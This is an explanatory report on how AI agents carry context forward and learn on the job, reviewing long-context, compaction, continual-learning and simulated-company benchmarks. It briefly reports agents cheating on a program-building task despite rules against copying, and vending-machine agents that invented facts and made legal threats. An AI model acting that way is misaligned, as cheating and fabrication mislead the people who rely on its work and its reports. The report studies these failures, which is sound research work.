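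An agent could also save only one word in ten. Six weeks of talk would then take up about 216,000 tokens and fit easily into current context windows, but choosing which words to save would be hard. The 2.2 million tokens cover only what people said within range of a microphone, so they leave out whatever the executive saw for herself, as Mintzberg's Mr M. saw the empty rooms in the medical centre.

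### How well models use a long input

Fitting text into a window doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens. On average, the models' overall scores were 24.3 percent lower for lengths up to a million tokens than for lengths up to 128,000. The drop ranged from 8.5 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 60.5 percent. Part of the average drop occurred because the test harness cut the middle out of inputs that were too long for a model's window.

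The losses varied widely by skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieval (finding particular items in the text) dropped from 85 to 50, but its score for in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the input) was still 98. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, and it also scored 98 on in-context learning. Each figure averages over all lengths up to the limit, so the retrieval scores at a full million tokens were presumably lower than 50 and 47.

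This matters for the kind of context an executive has. A model with six weeks of transcripts in its window might learn the company's format for board papers well, because it would see dozens of them. The client's distrust of the motor firm might appear only in a single sentence from the third week. Finding that sentence is a retrieval problem, and retrieval scores fell the most.

Other tests had similar results. A 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, cited by Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), found that models do worse on longer inputs even when the relevant information is there. In *CorpusQA* (2026), which asks questions about whole collections of documents, the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 with 128,000 tokens and 51 with a million. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at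 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Most of the models also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, did so 3 percent of the time at the shorter length and 12 percent at the longer. For someone running a division, this is worse than forgetting, because the agent might attribute to the client an opinion the client never held.

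Many of the models in that last test are old or small. The better ones answer simple questions well, but *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that the performance of models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 "uniformly crashes" as the questions get harder. The paper's artificial tasks were only 128,000 tokens long, less than two days of talk.

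### Four ways to carry context forward

| Route | How it carries context | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer window | The full text stays in front of the model | More memory and computing for every new token | The model overlooks one item among thousands |
| Memory file with compaction | The model writes notes and summaries, and a fresh window starts from them | Extra model calls to write the summaries | A detail disappears before anyone knows that it matters |
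| Retrieval | Full records stay on disk and the agent searches them | Storage and extra search steps | The agent never runs the search that would find the fact |
| Updating the weights | Developers train the model further on its own experience | Training runs, and data showing what was right | New learning damages old knowledge, and single facts are hard to correct |

Many systems combine the first three. Longer windows are the simplest, but producing each token takes more computation as the text before it grows. Belcak and colleagues found that generating text on three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

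They then tried replacing long windows with frequent compaction, capping the window at between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens on six benchmarks of multi-step work, such as repairing software and looking up facts. Compared with keeping the full history, this changed Claude Opus 4.5's scores by between -3.7 and +5.6 points, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by between -3.3 and +4.4. In an extreme version, the model updated its summary after every action and lost everything else. Even then, Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 70.0 percent with the full history.

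These results suggest that an agent doesn't need its whole history in its context window to keep working. But the tasks had a fixed goal, which the harness repeated in every new window. Salle and colleagues ran longer tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour, and in their set-up the summary replaced the original instructions as well. For the two models with million-token windows, the frequency of compaction hardly affected scores. The researchers attribute this to the files on disk, which let an agent recover its progress by reading its own work.

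Information that wasn't in the files was kept much less reliably. The program-building task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, although the prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. The lost rules don't explain the cheating, because it began before the model wrote its first summary.

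Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and agents. Summaries lost 6 percent of the users' statements about what to build, 36 percent of their instructions about how to work and 37 percent of their instructions about what to leave alone. A language model did the sorting and judging, so the exact figures are uncertain, but noise is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. "Don't use this motor firm for the hospital group" is an instruction about what to leave alone, and the agent couldn't recover it from the finished product because it would never show up there.

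Over six weeks of talk, an agent that compacted after every 160,000 tokens, the lowest threshold in the study, would compact at least 13 times. One that waited until a million-token window was 90 percent full would compact twice. A harness can also protect rules by keeping the original instructions outside the summary. That works for what the user knew on the first day, but not for something the account manager mentions in week three. The agent also cannot easily tell that something is missing because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes, errors in a summary are not detectable from the summary alone.

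Retrieval avoids the loss by keeping everything. Belcak and colleagues describe an agent that tosses a coin many times and later has to report one particular toss. Any summary of limited size must eventually fail at this, but an agent with a searchable log can look up the answer. They also put long documents on disk and let the models read selectively instead of loading everything at once. Across seven benchmarks, this raised GPT 5.6 Sol's scores by 1 to 31 points, while Opus 4.5's results ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40.

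The agent in the coin example has a specific thing to look for. Salle and colleagues tested an archive in a less tidy setting. They saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. Scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the archive helped the agent recover any of the lost rules.

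Some knowledge is also spread across many places. In one experiment, an agent that relied on compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research test but 0.1 on a test where nearly every line of the input affects the answer. An executive's sense of which colleagues exaggerate their forecasts is more like the knowledge needed for the second test, because it comes from dozens of small observations that would mean little separately.

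Updating the weights might preserve that kind of knowledge better. The main obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, is that a network stores its knowledge across all its weights, so changing them to add something new can overwrite older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The human brain avoids this by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes gradually.

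Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in this claim. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, also argues that recent research has brought continual learning closer than people commonly assume.

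Even without forgetting, weight updates would make some of the six steps harder. Training needs evidence of what was right, and if the agent turns down the April contract, nobody may ever find out whether that was wise. A false belief would be harder to remove from the weights, where it has no obvious location, than from a memory file, where deleting a line takes a moment. A developer that trained one shared model on many companies' experience would also have to keep the hospital group's complaint from reaching the motor firm's own agent.

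### What an agent can do that an executive can't

Agents also have large advantages in gathering context. One is reading speed, which Albanie stressed. As Patel put it to Amodei, an AI could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. If the hospital group once complained in an email that everyone has forgotten, the agent is more likely than a new executive to find it.

A company can also run many copies of an agent at once. A chief executive can attend only one meeting at a time, but copies of one agent could sit in on every meeting and pass on what they learned. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicts that billions of human-like AIs will eventually copy and merge their knowledge, and he thinks people underestimate how much this would change. A commenter on the essay adds that a collective of agents could find out what it was bad at, build its own training exercises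 and learn new jobs faster than people do, even if it needed a thousand times as much data.

For now, copies would have to merge their knowledge through notes, summaries and searches, with the failures described above. If a hundred copies each wrote a page a day, someone would have to decide which lines mattered. Copies also can't speed up events. The commenter concedes that the collective could not learn to win a war by copying itself, because it can't send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. The centrifuge division had one price rise in March and lost two distributors, and a hundred observers would still have seen those events only once. People's patience and trust don't grow with the number of copies either. The hospital buyer has lunch with one person from the company and probably wouldn't do the same with a hundred agents.

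### Is learning on the job the bottleneck?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses why people are valuable. It wouldn't be worth building one training programme for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, whereas a person learns both from a little feedback. He expects AI laboratories to make progress on continual learning but thinks that matching humans may take another 5 to 10 years.

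AI companies pay for a great many training exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. He also argues that most of these would be pointless if the companies expected models to learn on the job soon. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he adds that the companies are throwing away their most valuable data.

Amodei responds to the point about spending by saying that Anthropic doesn't aim to cover every skill. It trains on many tasks so that the model generalises to others, as earlier models did once developers trained them on text from the whole internet. This weakens Patel's inference, since companies might buy the same exercises whether or not on-the-job learning was close. Patel accepts that teaching the model once to use a browser is also cheaper than having each copy learn it separately.

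On the main question, Amodei says a model's broad knowledge and its ability to learn within its context window "may just be enough". He describes this kind of learning as a little weaker and shorter-term than what humans do on the job. His evidence comes from programming. Anthropic has engineers who no longer write any code, and he says users of its coding agent seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory. Amodei took that as support for his view, since it would mean that a model can learn from the context window what a new employee takes six months to learn.

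They seem to agree about code but disagree about how many other jobs resemble it. Patel's example is his video editors, who learn his taste and his audience's over several months. He rates models at perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, but finds that they don't improve with feedback as an employee would. Amodei thinks a future system could study the old interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions, then question Patel and his staff. That plan includes noticing and asking as well as reading. He guessed there was about an even chance that, within one to three years, a system would match an editor with six months' experience. Both men are arguing partly from their own businesses, and Amodei's company sells AI models.

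Much of an editor's context survives in finished videos, but most of an executive's is never written down, so her job fits Patel's argument better than programming does.

Other laboratory leaders were also divided. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He leaned towards thinking that general intelligence needs one or two more big innovations, and he wanted models to store only the important things, as the brain does. Storing only the important things is the third of the six steps, and it is difficult for the reason given in the argument about *H*₁ and *H*₂. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence sided with Patel, Transformer reports, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying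 way" during 2026. Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, but that most of the economic value would arrive without it.

Other weaknesses may matter more. Amodei said in the same interview that models could not yet operate a computer reliably enough to do a job like the editor's. Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO on AI safety, agentic systems at India summit* (2026) reports that Hassabis, at a summit in New Delhi in February, listed continual learning alongside trouble with long-term plans and a lack of consistency, which he called probably one of the biggest issues. Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, reports his view that general intelligence could be five to eight years away. METR's finding that half of o1's failed runs ended because the agent gave up too early fits the view that other weaknesses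 matter more, since better notes wouldn't have helped an agent that stopped looking. By contrast, the founders of Engram, a company that works on memory for AI, say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the bottleneck is now understanding new and changing contexts, not raw intelligence.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes a position between the two. It considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect, and concludes that data shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

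If Amodei is right, an agent that stays in one job with a full archive and good notes should keep improving through its first weeks, much as a new employee does. If Patel is right, it should improve quickly while it reads the files and then level off, still making in week six the kind of mistake that someone corrected in week two.

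## Tests of learning on the job

Researchers can measure whether an agent keeps improving in a job or soon levels off by giving it a series of related problems and checking whether work on the early ones helps with the later ones. Ordinary benchmarks can't show this, because the harness wipes the agent's record after every problem. In much everyday use, agents also start without a record of their earlier work. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, told Snorkel AI (2026), a data company he works with, that coding agents re-read the whole codebase whenever someone starts a new session.

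*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, CL-Bench. The problems in a sequence share a hidden structure, which an agent can't know from its training but can work out from experience. The team couldn't simply put questions from existing benchmarks in sequence, because solving one needn't help with the next. Asawa (2026) gives the example of competition mathematics in a talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence*. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that there was something to learn.

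| Sequence | Problems | What earlier problems can teach | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a database | 40 | What the cryptic table and column names mean | Correct answers after few exploratory queries |
| Bugs in two open-source projects | 19 | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests | Working repairs in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | An accurate map of occupied frequencies |
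| Survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits matter across five different studies | Better estimates than the study's overall average |
| Poker | 120 | How each opponent bets | Money won |
| Furniture sales | 12 | How fast sales grow for each kind of product and shop | Accurate five-year forecasts |

The database sequence is the closest to office work. Its database holds Amazon product reviews, but the researchers disguised the labels and made the records inconsistent. For example, a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and electronics prices are in cents while prices for office products are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. Once it knows what "vrf" means, it can count the verified purchases of electronics with a single query.

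### Separating learning from ability

A high score on such a sequence could come from learning or from being good at databases to begin with. To tell these apart, Asawa and colleagues run each agent twice. In one run it keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other the harness resets it before every problem. The gain on problem *t* is the difference in reward:

gain(*t*) = reward(*t*) with experience kept − reward(*t*) after a reset.

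A hard problem lowers both rewards and a capable model raises both, so what remains is mainly the effect of experience.

In an example with invented numbers, two agents answer five database questions, with up to 15 queries allowed for each. The reward for a correct answer is the share of queries left unused. The strong agent always needs six queries. The weaker one needs 12 at first but only three once it has experience.

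| Question | Strong agent, reset | Strong agent, experience kept | Weaker agent, reset | Weaker agent, experience kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank the strong agent first, by 0.60 to 0.56, although it learned nothing. The weaker agent has an average gain of 0.36 and is ahead from the fourth question on, so it would be the better choice for a job that lasts months.

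Rewards in the six sequences have different units, so the researchers also divide the gain by the room for improvement that the agent had:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward after resets) / (maximum reward − average reward after resets).

For the weaker agent this is 0.36 / (1 − 0.20), or 45 percent, and for the strong agent it is zero.

No learner could reach 100 percent on this scale. To reach the maximum for the database, an agent would have to answer even the first question without looking at anything. In the radio sequence, all 13 channels count towards the score from the start, although the narrow ones are almost entirely silent for the first 30 scans. A normalised gain of 25 percent is therefore more than a quarter of what a perfect learner could achieve, but it is unclear how much more. It is also unclear how well a person would do. According to Snorkel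 AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, human baselines for some of the sequences are still being developed.

### Memory systems against plain text

The simplest agents in the test kept the full record of earlier problems in the context window. Others used a notepad, which the model rewrote as it worked and reread at each step. The test also included Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and loads the ten that seem most relevant, and ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem. Asawa and colleagues tested two commercial coding harnesses as well, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which compact long records automatically. None of the agents updated its weights, so the test did not cover the fourth route to continual learning.

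The table gives normalised gain in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals where the researchers calculated them.

| Model | Full record in window | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | – | – | 23.9 ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | – | – | – | – |
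| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | – | – | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record beats dedicated memory systems, but their figures support only the slightly weaker claim that no memory system clearly beats it. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full record on gain. It earned less reward overall, but the confidence intervals overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad than with the full record. In Snorkel AI's somewhat different totals for the same 12 systems, Mem0 leads the full record by 22.4 to 18.9. The case for ACE is weaker because a full run cost about $63, compared with $18 for the same model with the full record.

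The stronger model didn't always learn more. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper of the two Google models, gained far more from experience than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Most of the learning happened in three of the six sequences. On the database, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.21 without experience and 0.55 with it. GPT-5.4 with the full record rose from 0.22 to 0.51 on radio monitoring, and Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad rose from 0.36 to 0.84 on furniture sales.

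In the other three, experience often made the systems worse. Seven of the 12 did worse on the disease studies, five at poker and four on the bugs. Many of these drops are small enough to be chance, but the drop for Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad at poker is not. It won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands, compared with about 317 when the harness reset it before each hand. The same model won 340 with the full record in its context window, so the notes seem to have been the problem.

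The largest gain on the bugs was Mem0's, from an average reward of 0.43 to 0.58. By comparison, maintainers in METR's repository experiment were about ten times as fast as newcomers. The maintainers had known their code for much longer than the agents, which worked on only nine or ten bugs, and the agents had less to gain because they could read unfamiliar code quickly. Even so, the agents gained much less from working on a project than the maintainers apparently had.

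Asawa cautions that the sequences are only of medium length, so they may not test the limits of keeping the full record. That approach can't be enough for a job that lasts weeks, because the record would outgrow the context window. The agent would then have to summarise, take notes or search, and those methods did no better here.

### When the facts change

After the twentieth question, the researchers change the database while the agent is still using it. They rename one table, so a query that uses the old name fails and alerts the agent to the problem. Their change to the electronics prices is harder to notice. They put current prices in a new column but leave the old column in place, so an agent that relies on its notes gets a plausible but outdated answer. An executive could make the same mistake by relying on a report of the division's costs that finance has since replaced.

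The poker opponents also change during the sequence, and the bugs come from one project and then another. The other three sequences only appear to change. For instance, new radio channels come on the air, but they were on the list from the beginning.

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents stick to an early, mistaken belief even after feedback that their answers were wrong. To study this, they split each system's gain into the gain on the first problem after each change, when the agent has only older experience to draw on, and the gain on later problems, when it has seen the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept the most useful knowledge across changes but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the systems with full records adapted quickly, though GPT-5.4 with the full record carried almost nothing over. These comparisons rest on few problems, since the database sequence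 has only two "first" problems, one of which is its opening question.

In the furniture sequence, an agent received a score of 0.945 and concluded that it had forecast too many sales in New York. It therefore predicted that sales of one bed frame would stay at about 228 a year for five years. When its next score was 0.936, it concluded that it had forecast too few and predicted growth of 16 percent a year, from 321 to 580. The scores did not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Both times, the agent inferred too much from one number and let the latest result outweigh everything it had seen before.

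The other agent was working through the disease studies and had kept notes on the earlier ones. In the fifteenth study, 28 of the 36 patient groups depended on traits not recorded in that study. The agent needed evidence from the earlier studies, but it dismissed the groups as "cohort definitions from a different study schema that don't apply here" and gave all 28 the same three survival figures. It had managed the noticing, asking and recording but failed at recall, and its reward was close to zero.

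### Newer models and a board game

The newest model in CL-Bench dates from April 2026. A test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers newer models. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. An experienced player needs two to four hours to play the part used in the test. An agent plays it ten times and may take notes. Its final score is the better of its last two games.

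In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same at the end as at the beginning, even over 30 games. They kept making the same tactical mistakes. They also experimented little, although the early games didn't count. Each model used one type of card deck in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another.

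That result is out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page now compares full runs with runs of only two games, in which the agent has no time to practise. This follows the same logic as CL-Bench's gain. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was zero or negative. Models have evidently become better at learning from their own notes quite quickly.

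Thirteen people completed the same exercise for comparison. Ten games would take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, roughly a working week of practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have outscored the median participant on average and occasionally matched the best one. Some of their score comes from skill they had from the start, so these results don't show that they learn faster than people.

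More practice may not help much. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games and found that the extra eight made little difference, which is consistent with Patel's view. But it stopped those runs in September, before it reported the result for Opus 5.5, so newer models might do better. The auditors, Generality Labs, criticised the note-taking set-up because agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to know whether models do this unprompted. An employer would want to know that too, but could also instruct the agent to tidy its notes.

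Agents do improve when they work on a single task for longer. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, followed several models for up to 12 hours on 134 tasks. The average score of Claude Opus 4.8 after *t* hours closely fits the curve

S(*t*) = 0.55 / (1 + (0.8/*t*)^0.93).

The curve gives a score of about 0.30 after one hour and 0.51 after 12. If it held for a 40-hour week, the score would reach only about 0.54. A rising score on one task also doesn't show whether the agent would start its next task any better, which CL-Bench measures.

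### An intern who has to ask

A CL-Bench agent is given its materials at the start, and the database questions make it obvious that it must learn the column names. But new employees often don't know what information they lack. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested agents in this situation with Trainee-Bench, in which an agent plays an intern at a simulated company.

The researchers wrote 181 task templates, such as checking transactions, planning an advertising campaign and attending a meeting. They combined these into 50 scenarios of two to six tasks, each with its own deadline. When a meeting is due, the agent has to drop its other work and resume it afterwards, and attending may be the only way to learn of a new assignment. The instructions leave out essential information such as manuals, passwords and what colleagues would have mentioned in passing. The agent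 has to search the company's files or message colleagues, who are played by language models. One of them, Sarah Thomas in marketing, will name the right handbook if the agent asks how to plan advertising, but is instructed not to volunteer anything else.

Each task has a series of checkpoints, and an agent's checkpoint score is the share it passes. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, then its checkpoint scores on tasks that mainly test scheduling or searching for hidden information.

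| Model | Tasks completed | Scheduling | Information-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14% | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.70 | 0.34 |

All six models scored lower on finding information (0.45 on average) than on scheduling (0.67). Qwen3-VL was the best at scheduling and the worst at finding information. An agent that attends every meeting on time may still understand little about the company.

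GLM-5, which wasn't part of the comparison by skill, completed the most tasks of any model, 45 percent, while using its tools only 79 times per scenario. Gemini 3 Flash used its tools 232 times per scenario, more than twice as often as any other model, but completed fewer tasks. This suggests that more searching is not the main thing agents need. GLM-5 presumably searched less because it knew what to look for. These are all older models, and current ones would probably score higher.

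Fu and colleagues then tested learning by giving agents a second day with the same kinds of task in the same order but different details. After the first day, a simulated mentor told the agent which checkpoints it had missed. If it had failed to report a website problem, for example, the mentor would explain that it should have asked the personnel department who maintains the site. A memory framework called MUSE turned this feedback and the record of the first day into lessons for the second.

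| Model | All tasks, day 1 → day 2 | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 → 0.36 | 0.61 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.21 → 0.24 |

Both agents did slightly worse on the second day. Fu and colleagues explain that the lessons covered only the checkpoints an agent had missed, but on the second day it often missed different ones. Easy tasks produced few failures and so few lessons, and those few could mislead the agent. A person would also have learned from what went well, for example by noticing which colleague was helpful.

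The evidence for a decline is weak. Trainee-Bench tested only two models, one of them from 2024, with one memory framework. It also compared two different days, and the second may have had harder details. CL-Bench avoids this by running the same problem with and without experience. Trainee-Bench's result is better evidence that these agents learned little than that learning harmed them.

On some of the hard tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.24 to 0.83 as people gave it progressively more detailed hints, while its own repeated attempts to learn from experience added only 0.04. Some hints were advice about method, such as which type of algorithm to use, and others supplied context. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.17 on planning a team event, mainly because it chose a date when not everyone was free. It scored 0.72 when someone gave it the valid dates and the data files. An agent with a well-prepared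 briefing file has the same advantage, and this result gives an idea of how large it can be.

Finding things out is also easier at Alice Smith's company than at a real one. Her colleagues answer whenever she asks, and they never mislead her to protect their own budgets or hesitate to put a complaint in writing. Someone had to write every clue into a file or a colleague's instructions, so the test can't include anything that nobody had noticed and described.

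Neither benchmark involves waiting, either. Trainee-Bench's learning test covers two simulated days. CL-Bench's furniture sequence spans 12 fictional years, but the agent does the 12 forecasting exercises in a row, and its forecasts don't affect what the shops sell. The poker players start every hand with the same number of chips, regardless of the last hand's result. An executive who loses distributors by raising prices in March has to run the company without them in April. Simulated companies such as YC-Bench come closer to this, because an agent's earlier decisions affect its later position.

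## Simulated companies

In a simulated company, an agent runs a business inside a computer program that calculates how customers, suppliers and rivals react. A simulated year can pass in little more than an hour, so researchers can quickly test whether an agent learns how its company works and adapts when conditions change.

Hamza Mudassir and colleagues described an early experiment in Harvard Business Review in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and human players each ran a simulated car maker, and GPT-4o beat the people on most measures of business success. But the game's virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it did the best human players, because GPT-4o coped badly with sudden shocks such as a market collapse.

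In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a single vending machine over roughly 2,000 messages. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vending agents fell into loops, invented facts and made legal threats, and that they rarely recovered. Andon Labs, which has since let agents run real businesses, later produced a year-long sequel. Language models play the suppliers in both versions. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) objects that such a supplier can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe.

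### Five hundred days at NovaMind

Chen and colleagues built CEO-Bench, a simulator that mostly follows fixed rules. An agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also search a company database of 19 tables and read a social network where customers complain and rivals announce products.

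The agent can't see what customers want. Each customer belongs to one of 26 groups and has a private budget and a private standard of quality. Let *Q* be the quality a customer experiences and *R*(*p*) the quality that customer requires at price *p*. An ordinary customer subscribes only if *Q* is at least *R*(*p*) and the price is within budget. Satisfaction then follows the difference with a delay:

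S(*t*) = λ S(*t* − 1) + (1 − λ)(Q(*t*) − R(*p*)),

where S(*t*) is satisfaction on day *t* and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it changes. With an invented λ of 0.9, a tenth of the effect of a price rise would appear on the first day and about half after a week. Customers also decide whether to renew only every 30 days. Unhappy ones damage the company's reputation, which reduces the number of new customers, and rivals keep raising the standard that everyone expects.

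If the agent raises prices in week one, many of the resulting cancellations might not arrive until week five. The harness clears the context window at the start of every simulated week, about 70 times in a full run, and leaves only the instructions and a memory file that the agent edits. In week five, the agent can still look up when the price changed and who cancelled in the database, but its reasons for the increase and the results it expected are lost unless it wrote them down.

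Sixteen models played three times each. The table shows eight of them and a simple program that uses no language model.

| Player | Bankruptcies in three runs | Average days survived | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 462 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 294 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 378 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | 500 | $365,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 414 | $71,000 |
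| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 500 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 401 | $33,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 136 | 0 |
| Rule-based program | – | 500 | $15.8 million |

Thirteen of the 16 models lost money even in their best run, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Kimi K2.6 survived all 500 days in every run but still lost at least 95 percent of its cash.

### What the better agents found out

Chen and colleagues compared two strong models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with three weak ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. They measured, among other things, how well the agents chose where to advertise. Each customer group responds differently to each advertising channel, and an agent can find the best channel for a group only by studying where earlier customers came from. Random guessing would put 20 percent of the money into the best channel. The strong models put in a larger share than that,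 and the weak models put in a smaller one.

Each week the agents also had to forecast how much cash they would have in four weeks. In the first month of the simulation, the strong models' forecasts were much more accurate. The strong models also used the word "if" more often in their notes, but this third measure is weaker evidence of planning. All three measures compare five models, so they can't show that better information caused the better results.

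The programs that agents wrote reveal more about how they learned. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its customers by subscription plan and join date. It found that about 3 percent of the earliest customers on one plan had cancelled at renewal, while all 10,613 customers in a less loyal group on another plan had left. It then used these rates to forecast the next week's income. Nobody had told it that customers differed in this way, so it had noticed a gap in its knowledge and filled it, as a good manager would.

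Despite that knowledge, Opus 4.8 didn't build a lasting business. It attracted many customers early, became more passive once it had built up some cash, and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. Fable 5 had a smaller group of customers but kept it until the last week, and it kept revising its plans. It also spent 88 percent of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.8 and 11 percent for Grok 4.20. These improvements pay off in this market because rivals find them harder to copy than general ones.

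### A program with inside knowledge

The simple rule-based program that beat every model charges fixed monthly prices of $12, $25 and $55. It focuses on a single customer group, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising to it. It adjusts computing capacity to recent usage and does no market research or negotiation.

The comparison was unfair to the agents, because the program had context that they lacked. Chen and colleagues gave it the best advertising channel from the simulator's hidden table, while the agents had to work that out. They also ran 24 versions of the program through all 500 days and reported the best. Those trials used the same random seed (the number that determines the simulator's chance events) as the agents' runs, so the program was chosen for its performance in the same market where it was compared with the agents.

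An agent that had played the same 500 days 24 times might also do much better, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Their baseline does show that a steady, fairly dull strategy could have made $15.8 million. The agents had the tools to carry it out, so they mainly lacked the knowledge that it would work and the consistency to stick to it.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain. It uses each model's best run, which favours models with erratic results. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second because of one run, while its other two went bankrupt around day 190. If those two count as zero, its average is $3.8 million. All the runs also used the same seed, so a different simulated market might favour other models.

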